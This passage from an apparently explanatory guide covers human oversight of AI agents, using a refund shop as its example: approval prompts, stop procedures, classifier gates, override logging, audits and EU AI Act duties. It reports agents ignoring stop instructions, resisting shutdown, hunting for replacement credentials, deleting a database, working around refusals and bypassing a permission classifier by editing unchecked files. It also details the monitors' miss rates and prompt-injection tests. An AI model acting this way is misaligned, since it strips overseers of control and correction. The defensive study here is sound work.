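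This might take an employee half a day each quarter, and the provider may charge for the extra copy. The shop can also test its compensations by refunding $1 to an employee's account and trying to cancel the payment after an hour, then repeating the test with a one-day wait. The results will show how long a payment can be held back or cancelled in practice, and therefore how soon staff need to check the agent's work.

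## Human approval, interruption and takeover

The shop often can't recover a payment, so it may want a person to decide whether to send it. A person can step in at several points, and the information and time they have differ at each.

| Form of override | What the person sees | How long they have | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | As long as the task can wait | None, so a rejection wastes only the planning |
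| Approving an action | One tool call with its arguments | As long as the harness holds the call | Earlier steps stay done, and the held call runs only if the person agrees |
| Interrupting a run | A log of what the agent has done so far | Until the next side effect | The task stops halfway, and calls already sent may still take effect |
| Taking over | The task, its history and the steps still open | As long as the customer will wait | The person finishes it, reverses it or writes it off |

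An agent's plan for the cracked kettle might be to refund $40 to the original card, mark the order as refunded and email the customer. Approving the plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. When they later reviewed an agent's work, they relied heavily on its plan, as if the agent had followed it. The shop's harness can compare each tool call with the approved plan and hold any call with a different recipient or amount.

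Approving a single action is more exact, but circumstances can change during the wait. If the agent asks at noon to pay a customer and an employee approves the payment at four, a colleague may have refunded the customer in between. The harness should check the order again just before it pays, and treat unanswered requests as refused.

A refusal can also be ambiguous, because it may reject one action or rule out a whole approach. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify which kind of refusal they mean. If an employee refuses a $40 refund because the customer already has a new kettle, the agent might offer $40 of store credit instead,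 so the employee needs a way to tell the harness that this customer gets nothing further.

Interruption suits long tasks better than short ones. The refund agent may finish a complaint in under a minute, so an employee watching it has little chance of catching one wrong payment. It is more realistic for the employee to stop the agent altogether after several payments have gone wrong. Correcting an agent in the middle of a run often fails. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent doesn't get back on track, so the developer stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again.

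When an employee takes over an order from the agent, the harness should first block the agent from that order so that they don't both issue the refund. It should then list which steps are complete, which are waiting and which have an unknown result. The employee also needs to know how to settle a refund by hand, a manual skill of the kind Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

### Stopping an agent from outside

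A dependable way to stop an agent can't require the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" into the conversation only adds text to the model's context. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had instructed it to confirm before acting, and continued after she told it to stop. In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

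Closing the agent's window may not be enough either. The agent could have started other agents, a script that runs in the background or a job scheduled for midnight, and each of these can act for as long as its credentials work. The shop's stop procedure could have four steps:

1. Withdraw the agent's credentials at the payment provider, the order database and the email service.
2. Make the harness refuse all further tool calls and cancel the payments and emails it is holding.
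3. End the agent's processes, including any agents, scripts and scheduled jobs it started.
4. Ask the provider which payments went through, so that staff know what they have to repair.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials comes first because it also disables processes that nobody knows about. This works only if the agent has its own credentials. If it shares a payment login with a shop's checkout, stopping the agent also stops sales, so employees will hesitate to stop it. Some services keep accepting a withdrawn access token until it expires, so tokens that last a few minutes are safer than ones that last a month.

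The agent also mustn't be able to replace access that the shop withdraws. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got a login error and began searching through settings and configuration files for other access tokens. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token that way. The program that carries out the stop should run under an account the agent can't change. The shop can test the stop by having the agent schedule a $1 payment to an employee, then pressing stop and checking that the payment never arrives.

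### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Approval works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) argues that many don't. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The 97% approval rate for commands is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 commands if that many were harmless. People reject plans more often, which suggests that they think harder about them, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

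To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of its classifier, a model that decides whether a command may run. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

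| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding the testers to the classifier gains only about 0.6 percentage points. The testers blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

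This calculation holds only if people would answer the same way with the classifier running. With far fewer prompts, they might read each one more closely or assume that anything that reaches them is safe.

Detection fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them, would produce this pattern. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so some of the fall could reflect differences between testers who had answered many prompts and those who had answered few.

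Anthropic, which ran the study, sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than someone paid to complete a coding task.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

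### People who approved less, and rules that didn't help

In a preregistered experiment from the same month, Yan found people more willing to refuse. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3%.

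The testers in Anthropic's study had approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, more than twice that rate. Fatigue explains part of the difference at most, because the testers approved about 83% even early in a session. The tasks also differed in several ways that probably matter:

- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The testers had to recognise the danger in a command.
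- More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so participants had regular reasons to stay alert. Each tester saw one planted command.
- Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise, whereas the testers had coding work to finish.
- Overreach isn't always unwelcome. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it announce the trip publicly. Without the airport call, the approval rate falls to 32%.

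Neither experiment separates these causes. The shop can still copy the better conditions by asking for approval rarely and writing "Refund $40 to Ana Silva for order 1042, which has no earlier refund" instead of showing the raw tool call.

Another 35 of Yan's participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but more of the overreaching actions were carried out (148 of 245, or 60%). Participants approved 133 of those 148 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

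This is because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant tried to act. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw. Yan can't explain why this rate was so much higher than 40.3%. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. They felt no less in control than the other participants.

The share of overreach blocked differed by 20 percentage points between the rule-writers and the participants who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later without random assignment, but the gap was at least as large among participants who were randomly assigned. The experiment used four broad categories and a single imaginary day, so narrower rules might work better. For example, "never refund more than the customer paid" sets a limit that "ask me about refunds" does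 not.

A model screened actions for the remaining 44 participants, letting 8 run and referring 10 to them. Those 10 included every case of overreach, yet the participants approved 46.1% of the overreach. If the shop's harness flags a suspicious refund, it should therefore show the employee the reason, because a bare request for approval may look like all the others.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before editing a file or running a command, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, read-only tools run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also skip the check, because the user can review those edits in version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

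The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

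It works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, this stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about each blocked call before deciding, which reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.

That gain came with more misses. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and both stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. At the shop, it could treat "please sort this customer out" as permission to refund $500.

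When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The shop could adopt a similar rule, because an agent that keeps proposing forbidden refunds has probably misunderstood something.

The August version gives the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and has some rules that a user's request can't override. It blocked 89% of the testers' commands, but this can't be compared with the earlier 17% miss rate because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 cases came from real work in which the limits of the user's permission were often unclear.

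By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier article, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Tests by other groups

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, scope or risk of the change unclear. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's permission. The classifier did not check more than a third of the 253 actions because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 it did check, it allowed 70.3%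 of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, since Ji and colleagues chose hard cases. But they reveal a general weakness, because when the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file, which auto mode didn't check. A shop that requires approval for its payment tool should also check whether the agent could cause a payment by changing an order's status to "refund due".

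*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, run in October. The comparison included Claude Code's auto mode with its own rules, but used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so it tested the design more than the product Anthropic sells. No outside group seems to have published a test of the current version with Anthropic's classifier.

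The paper's main example is a routine command that cleans a project and rebuilds it. The project's own build file determines what "clean" means, so the command deletes temporary files in one folder but the source code and its history in another. Even an alert reviewer can't tell from the command alone which it will delete.

Wu and colleagues therefore built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a second model a short report of the effects. If the second model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks with damage hidden inside an ordinary tool, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. The six existing systems, including auto mode, allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. On a separate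 set of 682 tasks, the figures were 6.7% for Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-damage tasks, so another group should repeat the comparison.

The shop can't test a payment this way, but it can calculate the result in advance. A reviewer can spot the mistake in a prompt that reads "after this payment, the customer will have received $80 for a $40 kettle", but not in one that reads only "pay $40".

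An attacker might also hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a complaint that contains the line "refund this customer twice". Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts, made up of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. If all the repeats of a scenario turn out alike, there are only 72 independent attempts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 4%, rather than the 0.4% it would give for 720. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. Willison (2026), who has long warned about such attacks on coding agents, would like more independent confirmation.

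### How people oversee agents at work

Developers already seem to ration the attention they give to agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work and preferred to split work into small tasks that they could check at the end. One said that every correction by the agent meant another full review. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the results may partly reflect that company's habits.

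Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping an agent when necessary | 69.2% |
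| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Letting the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Becoming less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Approving requests by default | 20.6% |

The high figure for interruption is consistent with the earlier finding that developers rarely watch, because someone who steps in once a month could give that answer. These answers are all self-reported, and few people like to admit that they approve actions without reading them. Several interviewees handled the riskiest steps without the agent. One asked it to justify deletions and, if the reason was good, preferred to delete by hand.

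Companies that run agents for customers or staff have mostly kept the runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, the figure given earlier, and that 47% take fewer than five. In some of the companies the researchers interviewed, the agent only recommends an action and an expert carries it out.

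Only 60 people answered this question, between July and October 2025. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 56% to 80%, and they came largely from the researchers' networks and events. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the share may well be lower now. The survey also counted steps but did not measure whether the people who intervened noticed any mistakes.

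A limit on the number of steps would not help with the refund agent, which pays at the third of its five steps. So the shop has to choose where to put checkpoints based on what each step can do.

### Which decisions need a person

If the shop receives 100 complaints a day and staff must approve the payment, record change and email for each one, they get 300 prompts a day. One person handling them all would answer more than 50 before the end of the morning. Approving the three actions for each complaint together would reduce the total to 100 prompts, and requiring approval only for large refunds might reduce it to 10.

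A simple calculation can suggest where to draw the line. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposal is wrong, $L$ the loss that the shop couldn't recover afterwards, $d$ the chance that the reviewer notices, and $c$ the cost of the review. The review pays for itself if

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, a fresh reviewer notices half of the mistakes, and each review takes $2 of an employee's time. Reviews are then worthwhile for losses above $200. If fatigue reduces the share of mistakes noticed to 5%, the threshold rises to $2,000, and reviewing a $900 refund for a coffee machine costs more than it saves. Tiring reviewers with small refunds therefore makes their reviews of large ones less valuable.

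The formula leaves out harm that has no obvious price, such as an email that reveals one customer's complaint to another. It also treats each decision separately, although some affect many later ones. A false note in the agent's memory may cost nothing today and cause 12 wrong refunds by the end of the month. With these additions, the shop might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who or what decides |
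|---|---|
| A refund above what the customer paid | The harness refuses, and staff make any exception themselves |
| A $40 refund within the policy | The agent, with staff checking a random sample before the evening's payments go out |
| A $900 refund | An employee, who sees the order's earlier refunds and the total after this one |
| A correction to an order record | The agent, once the harness has saved the old entry |
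| A bulk deletion of photographs | The agent in a staged copy, until an employee has reviewed the list |
| A note that changes how the agent reads the returns policy | A manager |
| A new tool or a higher spending limit for the agent | A manager, through settings the agent can't edit |
| A complaint that threatens legal action | An employee, who takes over the whole case |

The value of $d$ is the hardest to guess, but the shop can measure it by copying Anthropic's design. Once or twice a week, the harness could show staff a fake, plainly wrong refund, such as $400 for a $40 kettle, and record whether they refuse it. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. The harness must discard the fake refund even if they approve it.

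## Recording overrides and learning from them

When an employee refuses a refund that the agent proposed, this stops one payment. If the harness also stores the proposal and the employee's reason for refusing it, the shop can use this override record to prevent similar mistakes.

### What to record

Suppose a customer writes on 12 January that her coffee machine leaks. The agent proposes a refund, and an employee refuses it. The finished record might look like this:

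| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Version 14 |
| Input | The complaint and the order record as the agent read it: a $900 coffee machine, delivered on 5 December |
| Proposed action | Refund $900 to the original card |
| Information shown | The proposal, the customer's photograph, the delivery date and the absence of earlier refunds |
| Decision | Employee 7 refused at 14:10 |
| Reason | "Policy": more than 30 days since delivery |
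| Time taken | 25 seconds, after the request had waited three hours |
| Later outcome | On 20 January a manager noticed that the Christmas deadline ran until 31 January, and paid the refund |

The agent was right. The approval screen hadn't shown the extended deadline, so the shop should change the screen, not the agent. Without the last field, the shop would have counted the refusal as the agent's error and might have rewritten the prompt in a way that made the agent refuse other valid claims.

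The harness can fill in most of the record. The employee can choose the reason from a short list and add a note if necessary. If refusing means typing a paragraph and approving takes one click, tired employees will approve. The harness should store approvals in the same format, because the shop can't calculate an override rate from refusals alone.

People can also override a system by waiting. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on store managers who received automatic stock recommendations, found that they postponed orders when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it didn't. An employee who lets a refund request expire has also overridden the agent, so the harness should record expired requests as a separate kind of decision.

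### When overrides help and when they hurt

An override, like a disagreement during shadow deployment, doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. The outcome often doesn't show who was right, because the shop sees only what followed the employee's choice. If an employee overrides the agent and refuses a refund, and the customer never buys again, nobody knows whether the refund would have kept her.

Field experiments can answer this question on average by randomly choosing which overrides take effect. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at a car-parts retailer. An algorithm flagged poorly selling products for removal from stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. The experiment ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In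 an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, and others, chosen at random, ignored them.

The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The algorithm had no sales history for these products, while the buyers could ask their suppliers, who already knew how well the parts were selling to car dealers. Profitability still fell overall because most of the range was older products, on which the buyers made worse decisions than the algorithm.

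*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Algorithms set most prices there, but managers can replace a price with a lower one. In both experiments, the company blocked the managers' changes for a random group of products. The first experiment covered only the worse half of the changes, ranked by a forecast of the profit margin at the manager's price compared with the algorithm's. The second covered all changes.

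| Effect of blocking managers' changes | Worse half of changes (12 countries, 15 days) | All changes (8 countries, 13 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237% is probably so large because some of these products would otherwise have lost money, making the total used for comparison small. In the second experiment, blocking the changes that the forecast ranked in the better half reduced profit. Blocking the others seemed to increase it, but this could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues suggest that managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but set the same discount in every country even where demand differs. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. Two weeks may also be too short to show the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season.

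These experiments measured average profit on ordinary decisions, so they don't show what the power to override is worth in a rare disaster. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes a pricing program that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Someone able to stop the program could have saved more in that hour than many mistaken discounts would cost.

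The results suggest that the refund shop's employees should concentrate on complaints where they know something the agent doesn't, such as ones about a new product or ones that began with a phone call. The shop could also copy Zalando's forecast and ask for a second opinion on overrides that look mistaken. It shouldn't copy the blocking when an employee tries to stop a payment that may go to the wrong person.

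### Turning records into changes

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions in ten days. The harness sends 200 of them to staff, because the refund is large or something about the order is unusual, and staff override 30. Graders who don't know which answer came from the agent then sort the 30 overrides:

| What the graders found | Overrides | What the shop changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't see notes of phone calls | 9 | The lookup tool, which now returns the notes |
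| The agent misread the rule on opened goods | 7 | The prompt, which now explains the rule with an example |
| The agent proposed paying a card other than the original one | 4 | The payment permission, which now covers only the original card |
| The employee was wrong | 6 | The approval screen, which now shows the deadline that applies |
| Both answers were acceptable | 4 | Nothing |

The agent was wrong in 20 of the 30 cases. The shop restricts the payment tool to the original card because that is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt.

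The shop should test the new prompt on complaints other than those it used to write the prompt. It should include some that the old version handled correctly, because a stricter rule on opened goods could lead the agent to refuse unopened ones too.

### Errors that nobody reviewed

The override rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, but the shop can't apply it to the other 800 decisions. The harness picked the 200 because they looked risky, so the rest probably contain a smaller share of errors, though likely some.

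To find out, the shop draws 100 of the 800 at random and has the graders check them. They find 4 errors, which implies about 32 among the 800. With so few errors in the sample, this estimate is rough. A standard 95% range for an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ cases is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96.$$

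For 4 errors in 100, it runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, or roughly 13 to 79 errors among the 800. If the shop repeated the audit over four periods and found 16 errors in 400 cases, the range would narrow to between 20 and 51 errors per period.

Reviewers also miss errors in the cases they see. If tests with planted errors suggest that they notice half of the wrong proposals, they probably approved about 20 in addition to the 20 they caught. That would bring the agent's total to about 72 errors in 1,000 decisions, of which staff stopped 20. The override rate alone doesn't measure safety, because another shop could have the same 15% rate with far fewer or far more errors among its unreviewed cases.

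A purely random audit may contain too few cases from a small group the shop is worried about, such as overseas orders. The shop can check more of these as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose 80 of the 800 unreviewed decisions concern overseas orders. The graders check 50 of those and find 10 errors, then check 100 of the 720 domestic ones and find 2. The estimate is 16 overseas errors plus about 14 domestic ones, or about 30 in all. A shop that treated the 150 checked cases as one random sample would estimate 64.

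### Moving the escalation threshold

The shop can also use the audits to estimate a number it previously had to guess. It set the $200 threshold for reviews, which cost $2 each, by assuming that 2% of proposals are wrong ($p$) and that reviewers notice half of those ($d$).

The first audit put $p$ at 4% for the unreviewed cases, which lowers the threshold to $100. But the range of 1.6% to 9.8% is consistent with any threshold from $41 to $255, so the audit is a reason to consider a lower threshold but doesn't prove that $200 is too high. A lower threshold also means more reviews, which may reduce $d$ as reviewers tire.

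For overseas orders, where 20% of the agent's proposals are wrong, a review is worthwhile if an error would lose the shop more than $20. Sending all 80 overseas cases to staff would cost $160 per period, and they would see about 16 errors. If the agent later improves and the shop raises a threshold again, the shop should continue the random audits, because they will be its only regular evidence about the cases that staff no longer see.

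### Reducing the agent's authority

Some results call for less autonomy while the shop works on a fix. Zhao and colleagues advised operators to return an agent to shadow mode when its record worsens, but left them to decide how much worse it must get. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose an error budget, an idea they borrow from the engineers who keep large websites running. If the operators set a target share of acceptable decisions, the budget for $N$ decisions is

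$$B = (1-\text{target}) \times N.$$

The agent may gain authority while much of the error budget remains. As errors use up the budget, more decisions go back to people, and once it runs out, the agent gets no new authority.

With a target of 95% correct decisions, the refund agent may make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A shop that counted only the 20 confirmed errors would think the agent could make 30 more, and might raise its spending limit. The fuller estimate is 72 errors, which is over the 50 allowed. Even with the lowest figure from the audit, the total is 53.

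The framework doesn't specify how quickly authority should shrink. The shop could freeze the agent's permissions once half the budget is used and require approval for every payment when it runs out. Payments to the wrong person need a separate rule, because they would otherwise count the same as any other error. Two such payments in one period might return the agent to shadow mode, regardless of the total number of errors.

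### What a falling override rate can mean

If reviewers rarely refuse a correct proposal, the override rate is roughly $p \times d$. A fall in the rate can therefore come from either factor:

| | Wrong proposals | Share that reviewers notice | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| June, with a better agent | 3.3% | 60% | 2% |
| June, with less attentive reviewers | 10% | 20% | 2% |

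Random audits measure how often the agent makes mistakes, and planted cases (fake refunds that are plainly wrong) measure how often reviewers catch them. Suppose reviewers caught 24 of 40 planted refunds in the first half of the year, and overrides fell in the second half. If reviewers still catch 23 of 40, the agent has probably improved, but if they catch only 8, they are probably paying less attention. Small samples can mislead, since a drop from 6 out of 10 to 2 out of 10 could easily be due to chance.

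Planted cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes. An employee who spots a $400 refund for a $40 kettle may still approve a $40 refund to the wrong Ana Silva, so the shop should base some planted cases on errors that its audits have found. The shop can also check review times in the override records, which takes less work than planting cases. If the typical review falls from 40 seconds to 4, employees have probably stopped reading the cases.

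Results like these go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examined 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system stays the same after testing. An agent with memory can change from week to week even if nobody updates it. The paper therefore recommends that operators define when evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The shop could treat a measured detection rate as valid for three months, or until it changes the agent or the approval screen.

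They also warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight, because people understand less and have less time to step in when agents delegate work and change over time. They don't assess how to test whether people can supervise an agent, which would require experiments with human subjects and a known failure rate for the agent. Without that rate, nobody can judge whether an operator trusts the agent too much. The refund shop likewise needs both audits and planted cases.

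Third, the rate may be falling because overriding has become harder. An employee's login may have expired, or a redesign may have hidden the refuse button. Timed drills reveal such problems. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving override rights to named roles, practising their use every quarter and recording how long each drill takes. In a drill, the shop could tell the employee on duty that the agent is paying the wrong people, then measure the time until a test payment fails. If this takes six minutes, an agent stuck in a loop that pays once a second could send 360 payments in that time, unless a daily cap stops it sooner.

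Telukunta and colleagues report from their own work on large companies' agent platforms that override paths, rollback and automatic cut-offs stayed useful only when people exercised them regularly, but they give no measurements. They also analysed 62 public reports of agent failures and judged that weak oversight played a part in 69%. However, language models did the initial coding, and the reports don't show whether drills would have helped. Their broader test of oversight compares the variety of the agents' behaviour with what people and their tools can handle, though they concede that operators can only approximate these quantities.

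### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups of these systems. Annex III covers uses in areas such as recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

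An ordinary refund agent belongs to neither group. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also explains that a system meant solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency has no "safety function", so it doesn't become high-risk as a safety component. The shop still has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that it covers chatbots a company has developed under its own brand.

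The shop's override records show each employee's speed and mistakes. If the shop gave these records to an AI system that rates its reviewers, that system would probably be high-risk, even though the refund agent isn't. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the high-risk uses in Annex III.

Four articles of the EU AI Act deal directly with logging, override and trials for high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use under its own name is both. The entries for Articles 26 and 60 are based on the text the EU adopted in 2024.

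| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Enable people to understand the system, resist over-reliance, override its output and stop it |
| 26, use | Deployer | Assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
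| 60, real-world testing | Provider | Get a test plan approved, normally get participants' informed consent, and ensure that people can reverse and disregard the system's decisions |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to Articles 12 and 14. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop the system in a safe state and, where appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The power to reverse does little for an action that nobody can undo, such as a settled payment, so the overseer needs to be able to refuse it beforehand.

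The logs that Article 12 requires could contain much less than an override record. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't mention the reasons for a person's decision. The log must identify the people who verified a result only if the system is used for remote biometric identification. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company whose staff approve everything may have a system that meets the design rules. Results from planted cases would be better evidence that the company's oversight works.

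The duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. *The CASE Framework*, published in August 2026, still gives the earlier date of August 2026 for Article 14. Legal 500 notes that the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. The Act covers a high-risk system in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that regularly replaces its agent's model and tools probably can't rely on this exemption for long.

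The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 60 is in a later chapter, so its rules for trials seem to have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a company runs a hiring agent in shadow on real applications, the agent decides nothing but still processes applicants' data in the setting where it will later work. A regulator could reasonably treat that as real-world testing, so the company should get legal advice before it starts.
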